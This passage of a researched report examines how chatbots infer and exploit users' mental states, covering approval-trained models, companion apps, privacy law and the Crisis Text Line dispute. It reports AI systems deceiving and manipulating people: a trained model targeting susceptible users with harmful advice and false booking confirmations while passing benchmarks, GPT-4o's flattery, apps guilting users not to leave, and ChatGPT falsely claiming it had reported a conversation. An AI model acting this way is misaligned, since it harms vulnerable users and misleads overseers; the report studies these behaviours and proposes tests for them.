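| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Warns everyone | 7.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 3.12 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 8.02 |

The last approach wins by only 0.08 points, but training can still favour it, because the other 98% keep getting the warnings they prefer.

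The chatbot also needs cues that distinguish susceptible users from others. Encouragement gains 4 points with a susceptible user and loses 5 with anyone else, so it raises the expected score only if the chance that the user is susceptible is above 5/9, or about 56%. If 2% of users are susceptible, a cue would have to be about 61 times as common among them as among other users to reach that threshold. A plea for permission might be that distinctive, but a tired tone would not be.

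### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Another copy of the same model played users who wanted help with a personal problem, a booking, a risky decision or a political question, and rated each reply from 1 to 10. For risky decisions, GPT-4o mini provided the ratings instead, because Llama's were not realistic enough. The researchers trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth, then repeated the cycle with the newly trained model.

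At first, all the simulated users gave high ratings to harmful replies. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and theft, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When a simulated pharmacist considered selling the pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets, the trained model called the plan clever and described it as a temporary loan.

Real users would not all reward such advice, so the researchers then made only some of the simulated users susceptible. The model received notes that described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice.

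The notes made susceptible users easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues tried other cues in follow-up experiments where half of the users were susceptible. In one version, the notes recorded only whether each user liked red, as the susceptible users did, or blue, as the others did. The model learned to target the susceptible users even faster than when the notes described them as gullible, so it needed only a consistent difference between the groups, not an understanding of what made someone vulnerable.

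In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users. Treated as a test for susceptibility, its harmful replies had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 80%, though nobody had trained the model to classify users.

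The researchers don't report an experiment that combined rare susceptible users with subtle cues. The calculation above suggests that such users would be much harder to target, because a model that was unsure who was susceptible would lose more approval from the majority than it gained from the susceptible users.

### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed conventional safety examples into the training, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked reliably in every setting. In the booking conversations, the model trained on filtered conversations stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged users from booking at all, for example by questioning whether they wanted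 to travel in such weather. Such discouragement is harder to recognize as manipulation than a false confirmation.

Standard tests also missed the problem. The researchers used two benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. When only 2% of users in training were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved some scores without making the model safer for susceptible users, so a developer who relied on these tests could wrongly conclude that the examples had worked.

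Asking the model to write out its reasoning before replying did not prevent the harm either. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. This doesn't establish that the model had a hidden intention, since written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answer.

These results depend on simulated people whom the researchers designed to reward bad advice. They show what training can do if such users exist, but do not measure how many there are. The effect also appeared in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to Llama. Williams and colleagues cite evidence from real people in a study by Wen and colleagues, where training on human approval taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. But that study involved lower stakes and did not test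 whether models singled out vulnerable people.

### The over-agreeable update to GPT-4o

ChatGPT also became worse for its users after OpenAI trained it on their approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions.

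The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also found cases where the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but no evidence that memory did so in general.

Tests before the release looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Two days later, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

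In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quoted, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can enjoy having their anger validated and a week later regret acting on it, but a thumbs-up given at the time records only the enjoyment.

The episode supports the first half of the mechanism, that training on approval can reward replies that are bad for users. It doesn't establish the second half, because OpenAI describes a general change in the model's behaviour and doesn't report whether distressed users got more flattery than others. The update combined several changes, so it is also unclear how much the ratings contributed.

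### When a user says goodbye

A program can easily detect some of a user's passing states from words alone, without keystroke timing. For example, a person who types "I should go now" reveals an intention to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, used a list of 60 expressions to find goodbyes in conversations with three chatbots. Users said goodbye in 12 to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

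The researchers then tested how six companion chatbots, designed to be a friend, partner or confidant, respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, then said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times with each chatbot, for 1,200 goodbyes, and classified the replies by hand.

Five of the apps used emotional manipulation in 374 of 1,000 replies. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleas not to abandon the chatbot and hints that it had something more to reveal. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so companion chatbots can evidently work without these tactics.

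The audit doesn't show why the other apps behaved this way. Their developers may have instructed them to keep users from leaving, or training may have favoured replies that did so. On some apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so some of the manipulative replies may have come from characters written to be possessive. The manipulative replies came after only a few messages in new conversations, so they did not depend on a long record of the user's weaknesses.

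To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the averages from both experiments.

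| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

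All five manipulative replies prolonged the conversation. The abstract reports an increase of up to 14 times, a ratio that is large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no further messages. The hint about one more thing added about three messages and 82 seconds. Some of that is unsurprising, since people had to reply to find out what the hint referred to.

The hint kept people writing by making them curious, and the other replies did so partly by making them angry. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. One offered to come back after eight in the evening.

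In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't require a close bond. None of the experiments measured whether people came back the next day. According to a later summary by the HBS AI Institute (2026), curiosity is less effective at keeping people in the conversation if they think the chatbot is trying to manipulate them.

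### Other ways to prolong a conversation

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists 37 design patterns that can work against a chatbot's users. Some are features that developers build deliberately. Replika, for example, rewards people for logging in every day. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after a long session, but the button to keep chatting is large and black, while the alternative is small text that reads "This was helpful".

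ChatGPT and Claude often end an answer with a question, a suggested next step or a hint at something interesting they could add. These endings can be useful, but they can also keep people chatting much longer than they intended. Joshi and colleagues point out that such patterns may arise from training without any designer choosing them.

One of the 37 patterns is targeting users when they are vulnerable, for example by showing them an advert at a weak moment. Joshi and colleagues have no evidence that companies do this with chatbots, but warn that a model optimized for engagement could learn to use people's most intimate disclosures to keep them talking. They compiled the list by reviewing earlier research and selecting examples, so it doesn't measure how common any pattern is.

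### Heavy use and loneliness

Longer conversations would be less of a concern if they were good for people. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied whether they are in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and MIT. They used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. They also ran a randomized trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days.

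In the first part, a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so an average over all users would reveal little about those who rely on the chatbot most.

The trial randomly assigned people to different versions and uses of ChatGPT, such as voice or text, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the assigned setting. Voice had mixed effects on well-being, which depended on how people felt at the start and how much they used the chatbot in total.

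A related paper by Fang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the ChatGPT study, linked heavy use to loneliness. Joshi and colleagues cite it as evidence that extensive interaction can increase loneliness and isolate people. Although the trial was randomized, participants largely chose how long to chat, so this link is a correlation. Chatting may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have chatted more. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign how long people chat, for example five minutes a day for some and an hour for others.

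A study published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026 has a similar problem. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *Social Junk Food* (2026), the study found that users who disclosed most to companion chatbots had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. But people who are already unhappy may have more to confide.

There is also evidence of benefits. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness because people felt heard. Deng and colleagues' participants often felt better while chatting, though some got worse after they stopped. A product could therefore comfort someone each evening and still leave them worse off if it gradually replaced their friends.

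Heavy use is also not the same as addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The review found that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but it found no convincing evidence of true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

### Delusions and mutual amplification

Agreement can do the most damage when the user's belief is false. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Dupré (2026) reports on an analysis of chat logs from people with delusions, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced those beliefs, including dangerous ones. Because the analysis concerned people who had become delusional, it cannot show how often this happens to chatbot users in general, or whether these people would have developed delusions without chatbots.

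Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realized what had happened and asked it to report the problem, it falsely said it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so software could recognize the problem in the text. The conversation took place in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the over-agreeable update, so withdrawing it had not removed the danger.

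In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation they call bidirectional belief amplification. The user expresses a suspicion, and the chatbot agrees and elaborates. The user takes this as independent confirmation and returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot then adapts to.

A small bias can have a large effect in such a loop. Suppose each reply expresses the suspicion 10% more strongly than the user did, and the user then adopts the chatbot's level of conviction. After seven exchanges, the suspicion is almost twice as strong (1.1⁷ = 1.95). If each reply were 10% weaker, the suspicion would fall to less than half its original strength (0.9⁷ = 0.48). Real people don't copy a chatbot's confidence so exactly, but the example shows why a slight tendency to agree could matter more in a long conversation than in a single-message test.

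Dohnány and colleagues also simulated this process. A simulation can show that two parties who influence each other could drift towards a stronger belief, but measuring how much real users are influenced requires studies of people.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) questions the comparison with folie à deux, in which a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close to them, because a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. The paper also points out that researchers don't know the diagnoses of most people in the reported cases. Some may already have had a psychotic illness, while others may have held a mistaken belief that they gave up once someone challenged it.

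### Do companies lose by harming users?

The market may limit this behaviour, since people who feel manipulated can leave, complain or sue. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and people who read the neediest farewells were much more inclined to stop using the app.

But the hint about one more thing got the most extra messages without making readers more inclined to leave. They rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but evidently did not mind. A company that tested all five replies and dropped the ones that annoyed people would therefore keep this hint, the most effective of the five.

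The GPT-4o update was also unusually visible because it changed the model for everyone and journalists soon took an interest. If a chatbot behaved badly with only 2% of its users, there would be far fewer complaints, and those users, who are best placed to complain, might like its replies.

Even if those users leave, the company may gain overall. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 20,000 are vulnerable. A new version drives away half of the vulnerable users within a year, but persuades an extra 2% of the others to stay. The company loses 10,000 users and keeps 19,600 it would otherwise have lost. Its overall retention improves, so anyone looking only at the total would miss the harm.

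Lawsuits and bad publicity could change that calculation, but they come months or years after the conversations, while a rating arrives within seconds. Training only on ratings leaves out these later consequences, so they affect the model only if the company adds them to the reward.

### Testing for state-dependent behaviour

A tester can check whether a chatbot treats vulnerable people differently by sending it the same request with different cues to the user's state. Williams and colleagues did something similar when they showed their trained model two users who differed only in character traits. The sycophancy benchmarks their model passed vary the opinion a user expresses, such as whether they like a poem, but not how the user feels.

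The tester should choose a request whose best answer doesn't depend on the person's mood, such as a comparison of two phone contracts. One version might begin "I've just had lunch" and another "I've felt worthless all week". A third could mention good news, to check whether the chatbot reacts to distress in particular or to any strong emotion. The tester would send each version many times, because replies vary from run to run. They would also continue some conversations for several turns and then say goodbye.

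People who don't know which version they are reading would then score the replies. For flattery, they could count unearned praise. For pressure, they could note whether the chatbot recommends the more expensive contract or urges the user to decide quickly. For attempts to prolong the chat, they could record teasers, objections when the user says goodbye, and questions the task doesn't require. Before scoring, the tester should remove any mention of the user's mood, because scorers could use it to identify the version.

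Some differences are desirable. A chatbot that asks a despairing user whether they are safe lengthens the conversation for a good reason, and a crisis detector may have prompted the question. So the tester must decide in advance which differences count as exploitation.

Detecting a small difference requires many replies. If 20% of replies to the neutral version and 25% of replies to the distressed version contain an attempt to prolong the chat, the tester needs about 1,100 replies to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Software can easily collect that many, but a few people can't score them all by hand, so a tester might have a language model score most of them and then check a sample.

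A developer can check whether training caused the difference by running the test before and after training. Suppose the share of replies containing an attempt to prolong the chat rises from 20% to 25% for neutral users and from 22% to 45% for distressed users. The gap between the groups grows from 2 to 20 percentage points, and training probably caused that 18-point increase.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a similar test for a related problem, using simulated conversations to measure how far language models reinforce delusions. If an operator adds keystroke timings to its chatbot's prompts, a tester could also keep the words identical and change only the timings. This would show whether the chatbot exploits how people type as well as what they write.

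A chatbot could pass all these tests and still target vulnerable people, because testers can only try the cues they think of, and few would think to vary a user's favourite colour. Williams and colleagues argue that a thorough check has to use the kinds of conversation the model was trained on, which usually only the developer has.

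## Consent, privacy and ways to limit inference

Users can have some say in which data they hand over and what the operator may do with it, even though they can't check how a developer trained a chatbot. Consent is the usual way to give them that say, but it works poorly here because people who agree to send a message haven't necessarily agreed to let software infer their mental state from it.

### Sending a message and agreeing to an inference

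The user who typed "im ok" chose to send only those words, and may have deleted the "s" to avoid telling the operator that they were sad. If software combines the words with the long pause and the deletion, then stores the estimate "probably low mood", the operator holds information that the user may have decided to keep private.

Some interpretation is unavoidable. Even replying "glad to hear it" requires a guess about the user's mood, and someone who wants a sensible reply can hardly object to that. Separate consent matters more for other uses of the guess, such as storing it or using it to choose an advert.

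Researchers can seek separate consent for collecting keystroke data. In the BiAffect study by Liu and colleagues, participants first agreed to take part, then completed another electronic form before they switched on the keyboard. This form described the aim of capturing keystroke dynamics and how much data the keyboard would collect. The keyboard never recorded the text, and participants could withdraw at any time.

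Terms of service are usually much vaguer. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) reviewed the privacy policies of 17 brands of brain-computer interfaces, virtual reality headsets and fitness wearables. Most gave broad purposes for using data, such as "providing the Services". The headset maker HTC wanted "to understand you and your preferences", which could cover inferring a customer's mental state.

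Research consent can be broad too. In the Finnish office studies, Kallio and colleagues asked participants to agree that later projects could use their data without asking them again. Their own organization's data protection officer worried about whether recruitment was voluntary, and the researchers arranged for people to take part anonymously. An employee may find it hard to refuse a stress study that their employer supports, even if the consent form is clear.

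### Competing views of privacy

One view is that an inference is a new disclosure and needs its own consent. People writing a message can judge roughly what it reveals, but not what software might infer from a thousand messages. Ienca and Farahany warn in Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* that laws protecting only raw brain recordings would still let companies sell inferences about someone's mental health or political allegiance. Pintarelli and Oxley (2025) want protection from such inferences whatever technology produces them, as they write in *Beyond neural data*. Oxley runs a neurotechnology company, which might prefer rules that don't single out its industry.

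*Brain Data in Context* (Susser and Cabrera, 2023) raises the objection that people constantly infer what others think and feel, and hardly anyone considers this wrong. A friend who notices that you are upset doesn't need your permission. But a friend doesn't usually keep a permanent record of the guess or sell it, so the comparison excuses only the inference, not everything a company might do with it.

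Susser and Cabrera prefer a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who defines privacy as the flow of information in ways appropriate to its context. Each flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the principle governing its transmission. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they can't sleep. The user is both the sender and the subject, the operator is the recipient, the information is about their health, and the understood principle is that the chatbot will use it to help them. If an advertiser then receives an estimate that the user is depressed, the recipient, the type of information and the principle have all changed.

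Such a change is a warning sign, and the next step is to ask whether it harms the purpose of the context. In Susser and Cabrera's example, a doctor's office adopts an app that sends patients' answers to outside companies. Patients who find out may tell their doctor less and get worse care as a result. Under this theory, a use of data can therefore be wrong even if the person clicked "agree", and a crisis detector can be acceptable without a separate consent form.

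The theory's weakness is its reliance on shared expectations. A chatbot can be a tutor, a search engine and a confidant within an hour, and people may disagree about which rules apply. Susser and Cabrera accept that the theory can't settle such disagreements, though it can make them more precise.

Supporters of a distinct right to mental privacy think that thoughts and feelings need stronger protection than other personal information. They argue that brain signals are especially intimate and hard to control, and that nobody can foresee what future software will infer from them. Magee and colleagues extend the concern to "cognitive biometrics", meaning brain data plus other biometric and sensor data that could be used to infer mental states. They argue that if eye movements or heart rate can reveal the same feelings as a brain recording, the law should protect all three equally. Companies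 would need opt-in consent, which users could change at any time.

One problem is that almost any data might reveal something about a person's mind. Magee and colleagues reply that laws on biometric identification also have unclear limits, and that regulators could issue guidance on doubtful cases. Such guidance would be harder to write for mental states than for identity. A regulator can check whether a fingerprint identified the right person, but researchers still disagree about whether mouse movements reveal stress at all.

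The definition may also be too narrow for chatbots. Keystroke timing could count as a behavioural biometric, but the words of a message probably wouldn't, even though they reveal much more about emotion. A law based on the definition might protect data on how long a user held each key while typing "im so tired", but not the sentence itself. Magee and colleagues mention a broader category, "mental data", for any data that can be processed to infer mental states. They prefer their own term because its link to biometrics and sensors gives lawmakers a clearer standard.

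Susser and Cabrera doubt that a separate right is needed. They see brain data as a familiar privacy problem, because online tracking also exposes preferences that people can't easily hide. They fear that a separate campaign would weaken the case for better privacy law in general. The two papers differ less than they first appear to, since Magee and colleagues mainly propose adding cognitive biometrics to the sensitive data that existing laws protect.

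A final view is that health benefits can justify passive monitoring if there are safeguards. Liu and colleagues argue that monitoring spares patients from filling out questionnaires, avoids memory errors and could reach most people, because 85% of Americans own a smartphone. The case is strongest for someone with frequent episodes of mania, who could agree to monitoring while well and choose who receives a warning.

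But the health benefits of monitoring depend on software that works, and the results for phone typing are still weak. The BiAffect study also had safeguards that went well beyond a privacy policy. An ethics board approved the research, and staff could arrange an urgent psychiatric evaluation for anyone who became actively suicidal. A company that cites those health benefits should have to offer comparable protection.

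### Why accuracy doesn't settle the matter

More accurate software can mislabel fewer people while exposing more people who are ill. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 50 of whom were depressed, the software correctly flagged 40 people and wrongly flagged 190. If an employer obtained the list, 40 people would have a real illness exposed and 190 would have a false label. An improved version that flagged 90% of the depressed users and only 2% of the others would mislabel 19 people but expose 45.

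The two groups also need different remedies. Magee and colleagues suggest that a right to correct data would be most useful for faulty inferences, since there is little point in correcting a raw heart rate. That right would help the 19, but the 45 have nothing to correct. Only limits on who receives the estimate, or on whether anyone makes it, could protect them.

### The Crisis Text Line dispute

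Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text message, is the best-known case of an organisation reusing such conversations for another purpose. In 2016, it promised researchers on its website that there would be no commercial use of its data, "Never ever ever". Reierson (2024), a former volunteer, found in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* that the promise had disappeared by the end of July 2017. That November, a for-profit company called Loris.ai was created, with the same chief executive as the helpline. In January 2018, it obtained a licence to use the conversations, with identifying details removed.

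According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Crisis Text Line shared messages from people in despair with Loris, which used them to develop commercial software that helps customer-service staff infer customers' feelings. Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and the helpline ended it three days later. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, Crisis Text Line announced that it had asked Loris to delete the data.

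The helpline argued that the data was anonymous, that its relationship with Loris was public, and that texters had consented because an automatic reply to their first message linked to the terms. In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, Trujillo (2025) adds that the helpline made no money from the arrangement and that Loris accessed no data after early 2020. Trujillo is the helpline's current chief executive and previously worked for an investor in Loris.

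One of the helpline's directors, boyd (2022), undermined the claim about consent by writing in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that no one in crisis reads legal terms. Anonymity makes people harder to identify, but it doesn't answer the critics' main complaint, which was about what the data was used for. EPIC (2022), an American privacy group that had earlier supported the helpline's work on sharing data with academics, argued that no amount of anonymization could make the commercial use ethical.

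The same account shows how a good argument for reusing data can be extended to more and more uses. The helpline first used old conversations to train its counsellors, and boyd thought it would have been unethical not to. It then analysed incoming messages to decide whom to help first when counsellors were short. This also meant using one person's data to help another without direct consent, but someone in the middle of a suicide attempt can't wait in a queue. Next, the helpline let outside researchers use the data, under contracts that forbade them to identify anyone. When the board considered Loris, boyd voted in favour, hoping that if more people learned the counsellors' skills, fewer would need a crisis line. With hindsight, boyd would have voted against it.

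Each step used the data for something less connected to the person who had asked for help. Nissenbaum's theory gives a reason to stop before the last step, since triage serves the purpose of a crisis line and customer-service software doesn't. That step is harder to rule out by weighing benefits alone, because Loris might have done some good.

A clearer request for consent could have deterred people from using Crisis Text Line. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asks readers whether they would keep texting the helpline if told that their conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer-support tool. If an honest notice would drive away people who need help, it is better to abandon the use of data that requires the notice. The helpline put a plain summary at the top of its terms, and texters can have their data deleted by texting DELETE.

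The outcry is some evidence of how people regard this kind of inference, though it doesn't show how many of the texters minded. In the Finnish office studies, security staff at one organization saw the monitoring software as a keylogger and at first prohibited it, although it recorded no letters. Kallio and colleagues had to negotiate for five more months to get it approved. They also found it much harder than expected to recruit participants. Neither case can replace a survey, which would have to ask about the purpose as well as the data, because the same person might welcome a crisis detector and refuse an advert based on the same estimate.

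### Limiting what the operator receives

The simplest technical limit is to collect only the text a person sends, so that the operator never receives deleted letters, such as an s typed and erased while writing "im ok". Similarly, Magee and colleagues report that Apple's Vision Pro headset collects data on what users select with their eyes but not on everything they look at. Collecting only sent text protects drafts completely, but the operator can still draw inferences from the sent words. It also prevents autocomplete suggestions from a server and stops fraud software from comparing a visitor's typing with the account holder's. A crisis detector would miss a plea for help that someone typed and then deleted, though many people would consider deleting it a private decision.

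Alternatively, the user's device can do the calculations and send only the results. Instead of the full log for "im ok", the operator might receive a median interval of 200 ms and a backspace rate of 14%. This hides the text and reduces the damage if someone steals the data. But the device could also calculate and send "low mood, 70% likely", a short message that would be more sensitive than the timings it came from. Magee and colleagues recognize this risk and would require the user's express permission before a device sends such an estimate.

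Processing on the device also can't keep a chatbot user's words private if the language model runs on the operator's server, because the operator has to receive the words to answer them. End-to-end encryption doesn't hide them from the operator, who is the intended recipient. A model small enough to run on a phone would avoid this, but might give worse answers and be harder for a crisis team to supervise. Fraud checks on the device are also easier to tamper with, because the fraudster controls the device.

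### Adding noise to key times

Software could also add random errors to the timings, but the obvious way of doing this barely hides a person's average speed. Suppose it shifts the recorded time of each key press by a random amount with a standard deviation of 50 ms. The error in a single interval then has a standard deviation of about 71 ms (50 × √2). However, a press recorded too late lengthens the interval before it and shortens the one after it by the same amount. Over 100 intervals, these errors cancel except at the two ends, so the error in the average is only about 0.7 ms. An operator could still easily see that someone's average interval had grown by 20 ms.

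Adding one random amount to every interval in a session, and a different amount in the next, would work better. In the earlier example, tiredness added 20 ms to a person's average interval, which also varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 20 ms. A program with a personal baseline was right 69% of the time. If the added amounts have a standard deviation of 40 ms, the total standard deviation rises to √(20² + 40²), or about 45 ms, and the accuracy falls to 59%.

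Fraud detection would lose less accuracy, because people differ from one another more than they change with their mood. A program that distinguishes two people whose averages are 98 ms apart would fall from 99% to 86% accuracy, which is still a serious loss if the program protects a bank account. The privacy protection also weakens over repeated sessions, because averaging four sessions in the same state brings the accuracy for tiredness back to 67%. Real software would combine many measurements, so both figures could be higher.

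### Deleting data and showing the estimate

Short retention periods make it harder to build a baseline for each user, which most of the better results from typing timing required. They also prevent uses that nobody had thought of when the data was collected. But they don't stop a system from estimating a user's mental state within seconds of a message, and deleting the messages doesn't remove that estimate or their influence on a model already trained on them.

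Deleting data can also make it harder to help people. According to boyd, Crisis Text Line stores conversations so that one counsellor can take over from another and texters can return hours or days later. OpenAI's safety summaries also require some record of earlier danger, and fraud software needs a record of how the account holder usually types. A company could keep records for these purposes and delete the rest.

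Showing users what the software has inferred lets them challenge mistakes and discover inferences they didn't expect. But it doesn't prevent the inference, and correcting a mistake can reveal more. A user who changes "sad" to "anxious" has given the operator a self-report, which it can use to train a more accurate personal model. A display could also upset someone in crisis, or reveal their state to a relative who sees the screen. Showing fraud scores could help criminals adjust their behaviour until the score looked normal. And if a model represents a user's mood only in its activations, there may be no explicit estimate to show.

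### Rewriting a message before sending it

Users can also change their wording. Soumik, Hasan and Shahid (2025), in *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy*, tested whether four tools built into Apple devices could hide emotion from software. They manually ran Twitter messages and lines of everyday dialogue through the tools, using about 40 texts already labeled with each emotion. They had seven language models identify the emotion. Five were smaller models trained on the same two collections, and the other two, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were given instructions.

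The table gives the average published accuracy of the five trained models on the Twitter messages. Guessing at random among the six emotions would be right about 17% of the time.

| Version of the message | All six emotions | Anger | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 97% | 94% |
| Concise | 76% | 87% | 82% |
| Rewrite | 67% | 68% | 79% |
| Friendly | 49% | 45% | 74% |
| Professional | 48% | 41% | 79% |

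The Friendly and Professional tools halved the models' accuracy, but hid joy much less than anger. The best tool also depended on the emotion, so a user would have to know which emotion they were trying to hide. In the dialogue, Friendly reduced accuracy for disgust from 79% to 16% but left happiness almost unchanged (88% to 87%), while Professional reduced accuracy for disgust only from 79% to 68% but for happiness from 88% to 47%.

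These drops probably overstate how much rewriting protects users. Soumik and colleagues took some of the test messages from the data they had used to train the five models, which gave the models an unfair advantage on the original versions. They also didn't train the models on rewritten text, whereas an attacker could run labelled messages through the same tools and retrain on the results.

GPT-4o's results suggest that much of the emotion can still be detected after a tool is applied. For fear in the dialogue, the Professional tool reduced the trained models' average from 86% to 31%, but GPT-4o's score only fell from 100% to 90%. The Friendly tool hid anger much better, reducing GPT-4o's score from 77% to 20%. GPT-4o's scores on the Twitter messages are less trustworthy. For five of the six emotions, they are identical across all four tools, and the 13.5% for anger is impossible with 40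 messages, since each counts for 2.5 percentage points.

The rewritten messages show why the effect varies. One person wrote, "I feel mad that you grabbed the toy." The Professional version calls the writer "indignant" that someone "took possession of the toy", which is stiffer but no less angry. The Friendly version says the writer was looking forward to playing with it. This hides the anger by removing the complaint, so the reader may not realize they did anything wrong.

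The tools sometimes add feelings to a message. "I didn't feel humiliated" became "I didn't feel humiliated, I felt embarrassed" in the Friendly version. The Professional tool turned a message with an unexplained abbreviation into a sexual confession. A user who doesn't check the result could say something false about themselves.

Rewriting also doesn't protect the original typing, which the operator may already have recorded if someone composed the message in the chatbot's text box. Writing in another app and pasting the result avoids this, though a fraud check may flag a visitor who never types. The most serious risk is that someone in crisis may not get help, because a tool that makes despair sound like mild disappointment could hide it from the chatbot, its crisis detector and any human reviewer.

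## What the law says about inferring and exploiting mental states

The law can sometimes stop operators from drawing conclusions about users from what they receive. Users can't do this themselves, although they can edit a message before sending it. In the European Union, the strictest rules depend on whether software infers a feeling from how someone types or from what they write. In the United States, much depends on the state where the user lives.

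### Rhythm and words under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data means personal data that results from specific technical processing and relates to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows both definitions in the current text of the law.

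Keystroke dynamics fit this definition, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which count keystrokes as behavioural biometrics, along with gait and voice. Under the guidelines, software that infers emotions from the way someone types uses biometric data, but software that infers them from written text does not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

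Suppose an employer's chatbot answers questions about pay and holidays and also reports to managers which employees seem angry. The AI Act bans the chatbot if it infers anger by comparing each employee's hold times and inter-key intervals with their usual pattern. On the Commission's interpretation, the ban doesn't apply if the chatbot ignores timing and infers anger from messages such as "This is the third time I've asked", even if managers receive the same report. A chatbot that used both words and timing would presumably be banned, because it would rely partly on biometric data.

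Oddly, the ban covers the less accurate method, because language models have estimated how pleasant people's feelings are from text far better than any program has from typing rhythm. But lawmakers restricted emotion recognition partly because of its limited reliability, and that criticism certainly fits typing rhythm. Employees can also choose to keep their anger out of a message, whereas few people can control the timing of their keystrokes.

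### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering job applicants, trainees, volunteers and people working from home, as well as educational admissions and online courses. A person may choose to use a language app that recognizes emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it.

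The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €140 million.

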